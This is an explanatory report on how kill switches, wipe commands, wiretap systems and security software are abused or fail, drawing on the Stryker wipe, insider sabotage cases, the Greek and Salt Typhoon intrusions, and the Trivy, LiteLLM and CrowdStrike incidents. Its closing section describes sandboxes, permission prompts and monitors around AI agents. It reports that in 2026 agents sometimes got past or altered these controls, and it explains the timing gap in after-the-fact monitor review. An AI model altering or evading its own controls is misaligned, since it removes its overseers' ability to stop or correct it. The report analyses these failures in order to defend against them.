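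Stryker at first said that it had found no malware. On 23 March it corrected this, saying that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, although the file could not spread. A scanner might have detected that file. But nothing Stryker has published suggests that the file did the wiping, so the Justice Department's description of the incident as a "destructive malware attack" is somewhat misleading.

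The clearest warning signs were in the management system, where a new Global Administrator appeared and someone then ordered tens of thousands of wipes in one night. A company that normally wipes a few devices a day could set an alarm for this, but an alarm alone would not have helped much. Devices were being wiped at a rate of seven a second, so if the security team took ten minutes to respond, more than 4,000 would already have been lost. A limit on wipes per hour would work faster, as would a rule that holds large batches until a second person approves them.

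### Filings, recovery and cost

Stryker told investors about the attack on the day it happened. Its first notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), described a global disruption and said the company did not yet know whether the effect on its business would be material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. A second notice the next day said that order processing, manufacturing and shipping were still disrupted, and Stryker filed a third on 23 March, according to Knobbe Martens' *Stryker provides update after cyberattack*.

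Factories were fully running again in the week of 1 April. Stryker has not published a total cost and declined to give MedTech Dive a figure for lost sales. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets calculated that first-quarter sales, excluding the effect of acquisitions, fell about $317 million short of what analysts had expected. The shortfall was roughly 5% of the quarter's $6.02 billion in sales.

The drop in sales growth, from at least 10% in every quarter of 2025 to 2.6%, overstates the damage. Stryker's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report, shows that a spinal implant business it had since sold brought in $166 million in the first quarter of 2025 and only $2 million a year later. This took nearly three percentage points off growth. Manufacturing and supply costs rose by two percentage points of sales, or about $120 million, mainly because of idle production, according to the same report.

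Much of the shortfall came from delayed sales. Hospitals still wanted the beds and defibrillators they had ordered, and executives expected to recover most of the missed sales within the year. Lobo said Stryker had permanently lost some urgent cases, partly because hospitals had kept its representatives out, but he could not think of any customer it had lost. In April the company kept its forecast of 8% to 9.5% sales growth for the year, excluding acquisitions. It had lowered its guidance by the third quarter, according to FN2's *Stryker Corporation earnings overview*, but the market for hips and knees had also slowed by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction was due to the attack.

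### What Microsoft and CISA advised

Within days, Microsoft (2026) published advice on securing Intune. On 18 March, CISA (2026) urged American organisations to follow it and apply the same principles to other management systems. Microsoft and Stryker contributed to CISA's alert.

They advised companies to give each administrator only the powers the job requires, and only over the relevant devices. A help-desk worker in Cork may need to reset Irish laptops but does not need to be able to wipe phones in Costa Rica. Microsoft also suggested granting the most powerful roles for limited periods, so that a stolen account is less likely to have them when the thief logs in.

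Administrators should also sign in with methods that resist phishing, such as a physical security key. A fake login page can trick someone into typing a password or a one-time code, but a security key will not work on the wrong site.

The most relevant advice for the Stryker attack is to require a second administrator's approval for a wipe. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* explains that in Intune, one administrator makes the request, another approves or rejects it, and the first then completes it. This also guards against mistakes and against employees who misuse their access. Mishcon de Reya thought the requirement would have significantly constrained the attackers and implied, without offering evidence, that Stryker had not turned it on.

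Requiring a second administrator to approve wipes does little good if one administrator can appoint the second. The intruders at Stryker reportedly created an administrator account, and Microsoft recommends requiring approval for changes to administrators' roles as well as for wipes. It also tells companies to prepare an emergency way to bypass the approval rule and to review every use of it afterwards. Companies need this because a phone may go missing while the only other administrator is asleep. But anyone who can use the bypass alone can still wipe devices alone, so it needs at least as much protection as the ordinary process.

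These measures make the wipe command harder to reach but do not limit how much it can erase. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* criticises the advice for concentrating on administrators' access and leaving broader questions of design open. "Tier 0" is the industry's term for the systems that control all the others and therefore need the strictest protection. Companies can also reduce what a wipe can destroy. For personal phones, Mishcon de Reya suggests managing only the work apps, so that the employer can delete company email but cannot erase the whole phone. For company laptops, which the employer may need to erase completely, the firm recommends backups that the management system cannot reach.

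### The misuse of Google's lost-phone service

Individuals can also wipe their devices remotely through services such as Google's Find Hub, which lets the owner of a lost or stolen Android phone locate it on a map and erase it. In November 2025 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Konni, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had used the service to erase victims' phones in South Korea.

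The hackers had first infected the victims' computers and stolen their Google passwords. According to Genians, they used the phone's location to check that the victim was away from home before erasing the phone. They then sent malware to the victim's contacts from the messaging account still open on the computer. Erasing the phone made the victim slower to notice the attack and harder for worried friends to reach. Google said that the attackers had not exploited any flaw in Android or Find Hub, and advised users to turn on two-step verification or use passkeys.

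Two-person approval does not suit a private phone, which has only one owner. Google could ask for confirmation on the phone before erasing it, but a thief holding the phone would refuse. A delay would give the owner time to cancel a malicious wipe, but would also give a thief time to copy the data.

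## Insiders who controlled an off switch

The hackers who wiped Stryker's devices first had to take over an administrator's account, but an insider may not need to break in. Some insiders have used an employer's off switch after losing their jobs, and others have made it unsafe for the employer to remove them.

### The disabled cars in Austin

Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, sold cars to people who could not otherwise get credit. In return, buyers let it install a device under the dashboard that could sound the horn or disable the ignition if they missed payments, according to the ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*. The device was a kill switch that protected the lender's money rather than anyone's safety, and staff controlled it through a website.

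In February 2010, cars belonging to customers who were not behind on their payments would not start, or their horns would not stop honking. The intruder gained access to more than 100 cars. Some owners had to call tow trucks, and some missed work and lost pay, police told CBS News (*Did Internet Hacker Disable 100 Cars?*). The dealership first blamed a system fault, and the trouble ended only when it reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). Police then traced the access to Omar Ramos-Lopez, a 20-year-old former employee, according to Engadget's *Disgruntled auto salesman bricks cars with remote kill-switch*.

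The dealership had closed Ramos-Lopez's account when it laid him off. He allegedly got in through another employee's account, according to a news report that Schneier (2010) quotes in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*. He first looked up particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 people whose cars had the device and started working through it alphabetically.

Police charged Ramos-Lopez with felony breach of computer security, and The Independent reported a $3,000 bond. These reports date from the arrest, so they describe accusations and give no verdict or sentence.

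Closing a departing employee's account is standard practice, but it does little good if the person knows a colleague's password. The dealership could have changed every password Ramos-Lopez might have known, or required a second login step. A daily limit on how many cars one account could disable would also have helped, since a dealership with 1,100 such customers rarely needs to stop 100 cars at once.

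### Davis Lu's hidden trigger at Eaton

Davis Lu joined Eaton, a power management company based in Ohio, as a software developer in 2007. After a reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access, he began to sabotage the company's systems, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. He could still run code on the servers that Eaton's staff relied on. By 4 August 2019 some of his code was overloading and crashing servers by endlessly starting new tasks. He also deleted colleagues' profile files.

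Lu had also written code, in case he lost his job, that would lock out all users if his account was no longer active in the company's user directory. On 9 September Eaton disabled the account as a routine security step, and the lockout affected thousands of users around the world.

Prosecutors called this code a "kill switch", but it was sabotage rather than a safety control, and it protected only Lu's own position. It is usually called a logic bomb, which is malicious code that lies dormant until some condition is met. Lu's code worked much like a keep-alive signal, because Eaton's staff could log in only as long as his account remained active.

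The Justice Department has given two versions of what set off Lu's destructive code. One press release says Eaton had placed him on leave and asked for his laptop, while *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says the company had fired him. Both say he worked there until October 2019, which fits the first version better. If that version is right, placing him on leave was enough to trigger the damage, even though an employer may choose leave because it is easy to reverse.

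Eaton found the first malicious code while investigating the August crashes, according to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*. Investigators traced the code to a development server in Kentucky and found that Lu's user account had run it on the company's live systems (Cluley, 2025, *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system*). Cluley writes that only Lu had access to the development server, but ITPro mentions other developers too, so the link to his account is stronger evidence than his access to the server. Lu had also deleted encrypted data from his laptop on the day he was told to return it, and had searched online for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. Cluley reports that Lu admitted to federal investigators in October 2019 that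 he was responsible.

Prosecutors charged Lu with one count of damaging protected computers, and he pleaded not guilty. A jury convicted him in March 2025 after a six-day trial. On 21 August a federal judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release, and left restitution for later. The maximum prison sentence was ten years. Prosecutors had asked for more than five years and the defence reportedly for two, according to Security Boulevard's *Developer Sentenced to Four Years for Sabotaging Employer’s Systems* (2025). Lu's lawyer said Lu maintained his innocence and was considering an appeal.

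Security Boulevard reports that Eaton's investigators put the company's losses at more than $360,000 and said removing Lu's code took over a year. The indictment's loss figure of "at least $5,000" is a threshold in the federal computer crime law, not an estimate of the damage.

Eaton could have required a second developer to review code before it ran on live systems. A reviewer can miss well-disguised sabotage, but Lu barely disguised his. He named the lockout code with an abbreviation of "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", which was the directory of the company's user accounts. Eaton might also have found the trigger by searching the live code for references to Lu's account before disabling the account.

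### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, built FiberWAN, the fibre-optic network that gave more than 65 city departments access to email, databases and the internet. He was the only person who could run it, so he did not need to hide any code. The California Court of Appeal's *The People v. Terry Childs* (2013) describes how he gained sole control.

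At first other engineers also had the administrative password. By spring 2007 Childs had changed it, and he refused to give the new one to his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, in case Ybanez passed it on to management. Childs also began keeping the settings of the network's main routers only in memory that is erased when the power fails. He said this stopped intruders with physical access to a device from recovering the settings. But after a power cut, the routers would stay offline until he reloaded the settings himself.

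Childs's managers had plenty of warning. Herbert Tong, his supervisor, learned in May 2007 that Ybanez could not get into the network. Tong needed Childs to finish the project and feared a confrontation would slow him down. He also assumed a built-in recovery feature would let a new administrator set a new password, but Childs later disabled that feature on equipment across the city. When Childs took extended leave, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove he had not used the passwords, so he never found out whether they worked.

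Tong finally demanded the passwords in early 2008. Childs refused and said he had copyrighted the network's configurations as his own. That May, when the department warned staff of possible layoffs, he told a colleague that he had "the keys to the kingdom". He later said this was a joke about his superior skill.

In June Childs angrily confronted a security manager who had come to inventory the network, and the city decided to reassign Childs. At a meeting on 9 July, managers asked him for the passwords while technical staff listened by speakerphone, ready to test them. Childs first said that he no longer had access and then gave passwords that did not work. The city put him on leave, and police arrested him three days later. On 21 July he gave the correct passwords to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, at a meeting in jail, which CRN's *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords* describes as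 secretly arranged.

The network kept running throughout those 12 days, but the city could not repair it, change its settings or add departments. It also had to postpone a planned power outage at its data center, because switching off the equipment could have erased the settings. The city paid consultants $646,000 to evaluate the network, and its own staff spent $220,000 worth of time regaining access. An expert testified that rebuilding the settings from scratch would have cost $300,000. A rebuild could also have disrupted city services for days.

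A jury found Childs guilty of knowingly disrupting or denying computer services to an authorised user. A judge had dismissed three other counts, which concerned modems he had installed to reach the network from outside. In August 2010 he received four years in prison, two of them because the damage exceeded $200,000, and the court later ordered him to pay $1,485,791 in restitution. Childs appealed, arguing that the law was meant for hackers, not employees with permission to use the system. The appeal court upheld the conviction and the restitution order in 2013.

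Childs said he was protecting the network from managers who were careless about security and not competent to run it. He had a point about the meeting, since three experts testified that it was unwise to give out an administrative password over a speakerphone. A defence expert added that managers do not generally need such access. But Childs had also refused to share the password with Ybanez, a network engineer who had passed a police background check, and at the meeting he did not give security as a reason for refusing.

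Prosecutors then exposed 137 usernames and passwords for the city's remote-access service by listing them in a public court filing that opposed Childs' request for lower bail, CRN reported. The passwords were one of two things a user needed to log in, according to CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case*. When the city changed them, it locked everyone out of the service until they had updated their computers. CIO notes that this was the first time the city's network had failed since the arrest.

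The city could have avoided most of this by insisting in 2007 that a second engineer have the password and that someone keep a copy of the settings where Childs could not remove it. Within days of regaining control, the city put a team in charge of the network.

### Why removing access can be the dangerous moment

Employers have good reason to cut off a departing employee's access quickly, since an insider can do a lot of damage within hours. In August 2012 someone logged in to Toyota's servers remotely and altered code that helped manage the flow of parts to its factories. Investigators identified a contractor who had worked in Toyota's IT department until the night before, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky. In a more recent case, two brothers deleted about 96 databases of US government information within several hours, the U.S. Department of Justice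 says.

But cutting off an insider's access can itself cause the damage, as it did at Eaton, or leave nobody able to run the system, as in San Francisco. The insider also learns that the relationship is over, and any other way in that they know about may still work.

Much of the work therefore has to happen before anyone tells the employee. Another administrator should confirm that they can log in with full rights, and save a copy of the settings where the employee cannot reach it. The employer also needs a list of the shared passwords and remote connections the employee knows about, so that it can disable them all at once, with people standing by to restore whatever breaks. San Francisco's managers had asked Cisco, which made the network's equipment, how to regain control, but they still had no working way to do so when they went into the meeting.

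Hidden triggers are harder to deal with. An employer that suspects one can first disable the departing employee's account on a test copy of the system to see what happens. This would be excessive for most departures but may be worthwhile for the few people who can shut down a whole company. Delay is also risky, because a suspected saboteur keeps access while the employer looks for the trigger. Requiring two people to approve the most powerful actions would make each departure less risky.

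### Insiders at AI companies

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that an insider at an AI company abused a shutdown or monitoring tool. In the closest known case, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. ByteDance did not say that the intern had misused a safety control.

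Some employees must be able to pause AI agents, change what monitors look for or revoke accounts, and they could misuse that access. An employee with a grievance could stop a service that customers depend on, much as someone stopped the cars in Austin. Another could switch off a monitor to hide their own activity.

The lack of public cases is better evidence that wrongful shutdowns are rare than that insiders rarely disable monitors. Customers would notice a wrongful shutdown of a popular AI service, and the company would have to give some explanation. If an employee quietly disabled a monitor, the service would keep running normally and probably only colleagues would notice. The company could then dismiss the employee without telling anyone outside.

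## Wiretap systems and security software as ways in

In 2004 unknown intruders began tapping about 100 mobile phones in Greece, using software in Vodafone's network that was meant for police wiretaps. In 2026 hackers altered a program that developers run to find security flaws, and stole keys and passwords from organisations that used it, including the European Commission. Both groups wanted the access that these tools provided, rather than to disable them.

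### How police wiretaps work

Phone companies keep lawful interception systems so that police can tap calls under a warrant. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to have them, and many other countries have similar laws.

In a mobile network, a computer called an exchange connects each call. It can also send a copy of the call to the police without the callers noticing. BadCyber's *The great Greek wiretapping affair* explains that staff were supposed to set up taps on Vodafone's Ericsson exchanges through a separate program, the interception management system, rather than directly. The program recorded everything they did, so an auditor could compare its record with the taps running on the exchange. Any tap missing from the record would be unauthorised.

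### The tapped phones in Athens

Vodafone Greece's exchanges could tap calls, but the company had no management system to keep a record of the taps. The interception software came preinstalled, and Ericsson charged millions of dollars for the extra hardware, software and passwords needed to activate it. Vodafone and Ericsson both said Vodafone had not bought these extras, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006).

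Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, intruders planted a program on Vodafone's exchanges. Investigators later found it on four of them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007), the main technical account of the case. The program activated the dormant interception software and hid the taps from Vodafone's staff. Schneier's *More on Greek Wiretapping* describes how the exchanges then copied calls on about 100 numbers to 14 prepaid mobile phones, where the intruders recorded them.

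The targets included the prime minister, the defence and foreign ministers, senior military and police officers, Greece's EU commissioner, activists and journalists. The intruders also tapped a phone at the US embassy.

The taps ran for months before Vodafone discovered them by luck. In January 2005 the intruders updated their program, and the new version stopped some text messages from being delivered. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson's engineers found the program in March.

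Vodafone's chief executive in Greece, Giorgos Koronias, ordered staff to remove it and later said the company had to react immediately. Removing it stopped the eavesdropping but warned the eavesdroppers and made the 14 phones much harder to trace. The Register (2007) reports that Vodafone also erased important logs and, in July 2005, destroyed the visitor sign-in books at one exchange. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million in December 2006.

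The intruders clearly knew the equipment well. Their program had 6,500 lines of code in a specialist programming language. But the skills to write it were available locally, because Ericsson had outsourced much of its exchange software to a firm in Athens. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the US embassy, but no court has established who was responsible.

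### Salt Typhoon and American wiretap data

Salt Typhoon is the industry's name for a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. The group got into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, among others. ASIS International reports that China denies involvement and calls the allegations disinformation.

In a joint statement in November 2024, which TechTarget quotes, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

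This last phrase could cover recordings, phone records that carriers had handed over, or lists of the numbers under surveillance. ASIS International says more specifically that the hackers obtained systems that carriers use to let agencies with court orders track people's communications. A list of numbers would be especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service, because it could reveal which of its agents the United States had discovered. In 2013, *The Washington Post* reported an earlier case in which Chinese hackers who broke into Google reached a database of court-ordered surveillance.

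Wiretap systems were one of several targets. A senior FBI official told reporters in December 2024 that the hacking campaign had begun with "much broader" aims (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*, 2024). The Record reported that the hackers intercepted audio and text in some cases and targeted officials from both presidential campaigns. At that point, US agencies thought the hackers probably still had access to the networks.

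In August 2025, CISA (2025) and agencies from several countries published an advisory on Chinese state-sponsored hackers whose activity overlaps with Salt Typhoon's. These hackers sought long-term access to telecommunications, transport, hotel and military networks. The FBI said at the time that Salt Typhoon had hit at least 200 American organisations. CISA recommended ordinary defences, such as fixing known flaws, storing logs centrally and securing equipment at the edge of the network.

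In August 2026 a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States, despite federal efforts to remove them. One carrier's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That suggests the hackers' traffic may have crossed the network, but it does not prove that the carrier helped them. The same month, *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers* (Underhill, 2026) reported that T-Mobile had physically cut a cable to disrupt the group's access, a simple kill switch that hackers cannot reverse remotely.

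A 2022 report warned that weaknesses in the US phone networks had created a "perilous" situation, according to Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*. The report came from CISA, the government's cyber agency, which withheld it from the public, according to iTnews' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. Senator Ron Wyden had pressed for the report's release and in 2025 blocked a nominee for CISA director over it.

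In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 wiretap law already required carriers to secure their networks against intruders. The commission withdrew the ruling that November, under new leadership.

### "Keys Under Doormats" and the law-enforcement reply

Long before Salt Typhoon, security experts had warned against building more access of this kind. By 2015, officials in the United States and Britain were repeatedly asking for a way to read encrypted data "upon due authorization", as Conner-Simons (2015) put it. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) argued that nobody could build such access without making everyone less secure. The title compares the access to a house key left under the mat, where a burglar can also find it. The paper's 15 co-authors included several inventors of modern encryption.

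One of their arguments is about encryption keys. Many systems delete each key after use, so that someone who breaks in today can't read yesterday's messages. If the authorities must be able to read those messages later, someone has to keep the keys. Whoever stores the keys for millions of people becomes an obvious target, since a single theft could expose all of them.

Another argument is that providing access makes a system more complex and so more likely to have flaws. A wiretap facility is also harder to test than most software, because it has to work in secret and few people may examine it. Susan Landau, one of the co-authors, has written that when the US National Security Agency tested phone exchanges built to comply with the 1994 law, it found security problems in every one.

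The experts also asked which governments would get access. A company that opens its customers' messages to the American and British governments will find it hard to refuse the Chinese government. In *Keys Under Doormats*, a shorter version of the argument, Neumann adds that police made similar demands in the 1990s and predicted they would lose access to evidence. Governments dropped the plans, and agencies found ways to obtain far more data than before.

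Law enforcement officials replied that a warrant is useless if nobody can carry it out, and that victims of terrorism and child abuse suffer as a result. James Comey, then director of the FBI, made this case to Congress in 2015. William Barr, then attorney general, went further in 2019, arguing that no product is perfectly secure anyway. Companies accept some risk when they keep the keys that let them update customers' phones or restore lost accounts. Barr cared about whether lawful access would add much to existing risks, and he didn't think that consumer messaging needed the same protection as nuclear launch codes.

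Abelson and colleagues complained that officials had never offered a design detailed enough to assess. Two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, outlined one in 2018. Under their proposal, a messaging service would secretly add the police to an encrypted conversation, much as a telephone exchange secretly copies a call. Critics objected that the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation.

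### How far the two cases support each side

The Greek case is strong evidence that a wiretap facility can increase the risk of illegal interception. The intruders already controlled the exchanges and might have written their own software to copy calls, but the dormant facility saved them much of the work. Vodafone had never activated the facility, so its customers bore this risk with no benefit to the police.

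Officials can fairly answer that Vodafone had the part of the system that could tap calls but not the part meant to check how it was used. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (2007), a blog post by a co-author of the IEEE Spectrum article, reports that the security researcher Matt Blaze thought interception interfaces become inviting targets. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed but stressed logging and procedure, both of which the post's author found severely lacking at Vodafone. Better records might have exposed the taps sooner, though the intruders had taken steps to hide them.

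The Salt Typhoon hacks give more mixed support. Carriers keep call records for billing and running their networks, so the hackers could have stolen those even if no wiretap law existed. But carriers held the data about court-ordered surveillance only for the authorities' use. US agencies have not explained publicly how the hackers listened to live calls. If they used the interception systems, the case closely resembles the Greek one; otherwise, those systems were responsible for a smaller share of the harm.

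Neither case was a direct test of a system for opening encrypted messages, since the phone companies could already hear the calls. End-to-end encryption, which only the people in a conversation can undo, would have protected what they said in both cases, but not the record of who called whom. US officials came close to acknowledging this in December 2024, when Jeff Greene of CISA said, "Encryption is your friend" (Gregory, 2024). The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its term for encryption that a provider can still open when a court orders it.

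We can't tell from two intrusions how often wiretap systems fail, because systems that nobody breaks into don't make the news, and neither do intrusions that nobody notices. Vodafone found its intruders only because they had made a programming mistake. The safest conclusion is that these systems attract capable attackers and that phone companies have not always guarded them well. Whether a better-run system would be worth the risk also depends on how much crime it helps to solve, which we can't judge from these two cases.

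### The compromised Trivy scanner

Security software poses a similar problem, because it too needs broad access to do its job. Trivy, a free program maintained by the cybersecurity company Aqua Security, checks other software for known security flaws. Developers often run it in a build pipeline, an automated series of steps that tests, packages and publishes each new version of a program. These pipelines commonly hold the passwords and digital keys needed to publish software or use cloud services.

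On 19 March 2026, hackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that many pipelines use to run it, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). A project that requested a version it had used for years could therefore receive altered code. The code first collected any keys and passwords it could find, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected and had little reason to suspect anything.

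Aqua Security had missed a chance to prevent this. The hackers had first stolen a key to the project in late February, through a mistake in its settings. The maintainers disclosed the theft on 1 March but did not replace all of their credentials, so the hackers kept their access.

The maintainers contained the March attack after about three hours, although Aqua's list of affected versions shows that the altered component was available for about 12 hours. On 22 March the hackers returned, released two more malicious versions and published some of Aqua's internal code. Aqua found no sign that its commercial products were affected. It builds these products on separate systems and adopts changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

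### How the attack reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a widely used software library that lets a program call many AI models in the same way. Its developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline. On 24 March, hackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM that searched users' machines for passwords and keys.

*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three causes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). All the steps in the company's pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could reach credentials meant for other steps. Those credentials were long-lived, so they still worked after someone stole them. And the pipeline did not require a particular, verified version of Trivy. Most of the scanner's access was unnecessary, because a scanner needs to read a program's code but doesn't need the keys to publish it.

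Dholakia and Jaff say the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library that distributed them, reports two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also counts more than 119,000 downloads, which fits the longer time better. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would give only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

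Some users were not at risk, because LiteLLM's official packaged version for servers specified exact versions of its components and did not use the compromised releases, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The developers paused new releases, replaced their keys and rebuilt the pipeline so that security scans and publishing run separately. They published a clean version on 30 March.

PyPI advises developers to specify the exact versions they use and to check a digital fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters the contents. A version label alone offers less protection, as Trivy's users learned. PyPI also suggests a "cooldown", such as refusing to install anything less than three days old, which would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions. But a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so developers need a way to exempt them.

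### The other victims, and a second attack on LiteLLM

The European Commission was also running a compromised version of Trivy, which it had received as a normal update. On 19 March hackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. Its security team received the first alerts five days later, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The hackers took about 340 gigabytes of data from a service that hosts public websites for up to 71 clients, including at least 29 other EU bodies. The websites kept running, but a group called ShinyHunters published the data on 28 March.

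Hartman (2026) identifies Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, as the first confirmed victim of the wider campaign. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the March attack on LiteLLM alone may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Australian investigators think the whole campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials. The two counts of organisations may measure different things, since stolen credentials do harm only if someone uses them before their owner changes them.

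Aqua Security linked the attack to a criminal group called TeamPCP, partly because the malicious code contained the group's name, but said the name could be a false flag. In August 2026, Australian police charged two men from the Perth area whom they accuse of being principal members of the group (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on the charges.

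In October hackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, this time without using a scanner. The company had accidentally made a master key public in May. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. The key led the attackers to three more access tokens, according to Wang (2026) in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Separating the scanner from the publishing keys was sensible after March, but it could not stop someone who already had a valid key. Aqua had made much the same mistake as LiteLLM when it left some old credentials working.

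### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Security software can also do great damage without an attacker. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program called Falcon that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a file describing new suspicious behaviour to look for. The file made the machines crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

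CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, roughly 100 times as many as hackers reportedly wiped at Stryker. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those that crashed belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

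CrowdStrike's analysis found that the new file used 21 pieces of information where Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read a part of memory it should not have. A program that checked such files before release also had a flaw and let this one through. CrowdStrike then sent the file to all its customers at about the same time. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon itself, but not these files, because the company wanted to respond quickly to new threats.

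Unlike Stryker's laptops, the machines kept their data, but repairing them took longer than withdrawing the file. A machine that could not start could not download a fix, so technicians often had to repair it in person. Some machines also needed a recovery key for their encrypted disks, and a few companies had stored those keys on machines that had crashed. CrowdStrike said 97% of affected machines were running again by 25 July. It has since released such files in stages and let customers decide when to receive them.

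Releasing updates in stages would help against attackers as well as mistakes, because it gives a company time to notice problems before an update reaches everyone. It would have helped less against the altered version of Trivy, which caused no crashes and produced normal results.

### Why security software runs so deep, and Microsoft's redesign

Falcon crashed the whole computer because part of it ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the memory and hardware that other programs use. A fault in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but after a fault in the kernel, Windows halts the computer because continuing could corrupt data.

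Security companies have good reasons to run their software in the kernel. A program there can see almost everything that happens on the machine and can block a malicious program before it acts. It can load while Windows is still starting, which lets it catch malware that tries to start first. It is also harder for an intruder to switch off, and it can intercept requests faster because Windows doesn't have to send each one to a program outside the kernel.

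Attackers can also use the privileges given to security software. In November 2024 the security company Trellix reported that malware was installing an old but genuine component of Avast's antivirus software and using its kernel access to shut down other security products. Windows accepted the component because it had a valid digital signature.

After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft pointed to a 2009 commitment to the European Commission to give other security companies the same access to Windows that its own security products had. The commitment made it harder to shut competitors out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, but it did not prevent Microsoft from moving all security software out, including its own. Apple had already begun moving security software out of the Mac kernel in 2019, and offered companies another way to monitor the machine.

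Microsoft has also taken steps to move security software out of the kernel. It met with security companies in September 2024, and in June 2025 it said it would give some of them a private preview of a system for running their products outside the kernel. CrowdStrike was among the partners. Since April 2025, companies in Microsoft's antivirus programme have also had to release updates gradually and monitor the results. But by the end of 2025 Microsoft had not banned security software from the kernel, and existing products still ran there. Some companies wanted to keep kernel access. ESET, a Slovak antivirus maker, said it remained essential for detecting new threats.

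Microsoft has also added a feature that lets Windows machines that can't start download a repair over the internet. This could have saved technicians many trips in July 2024. But it also creates another way to change a computer remotely before its usual defences are running, so Microsoft will have to guard it closely.

If Falcon had run entirely outside the kernel, the faulty file would probably have crashed Falcon and left the rest of the machine working. The machine would have been unprotected until someone fixed the file, a failure that is less visible but would cost most companies less. Moving security software out of the kernel does less to prevent theft. Trivy exposed LiteLLM's publishing keys without running in the kernel, because the pipeline had already given it access to them.

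## Sandboxes and monitors around AI agents

Like the Trivy scanner, AI agents need broad access to be useful, and they read material written by strangers. Developers try to limit the danger with sandboxes, permission prompts and monitors. In 2026, researchers or the agents themselves got past each of these at least once. Some of the controls were badly built, some were attacked, and in a few cases an agent altered the control. A patch can fix a badly built control, but it does little good if the agent has permission to switch the control off.

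### How developers confine and watch an agent

A language model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out the actions specified in that text, such as running a command or editing a file, and sends back the results. The model then chooses its next step. A long task can take hundreds of these rounds, and developers can place controls at several points in each.

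An agent's sandbox usually holds few files and has little or no internet access. A permission prompt makes the agent wait until the user approves an action. Hooks can check actions automatically and, for example, reject any command that would delete a folder. Logs record what the agent wrote and did, and a monitor, often a second AI model, searches them for signs of trouble.

A monitor can review an action before or after it happens. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines requests for extra permissions and can block them. Reviewing afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, but the warning may come too late. AINews reports that OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 model to review the work of its employees' coding agents within 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 more steps in that time.

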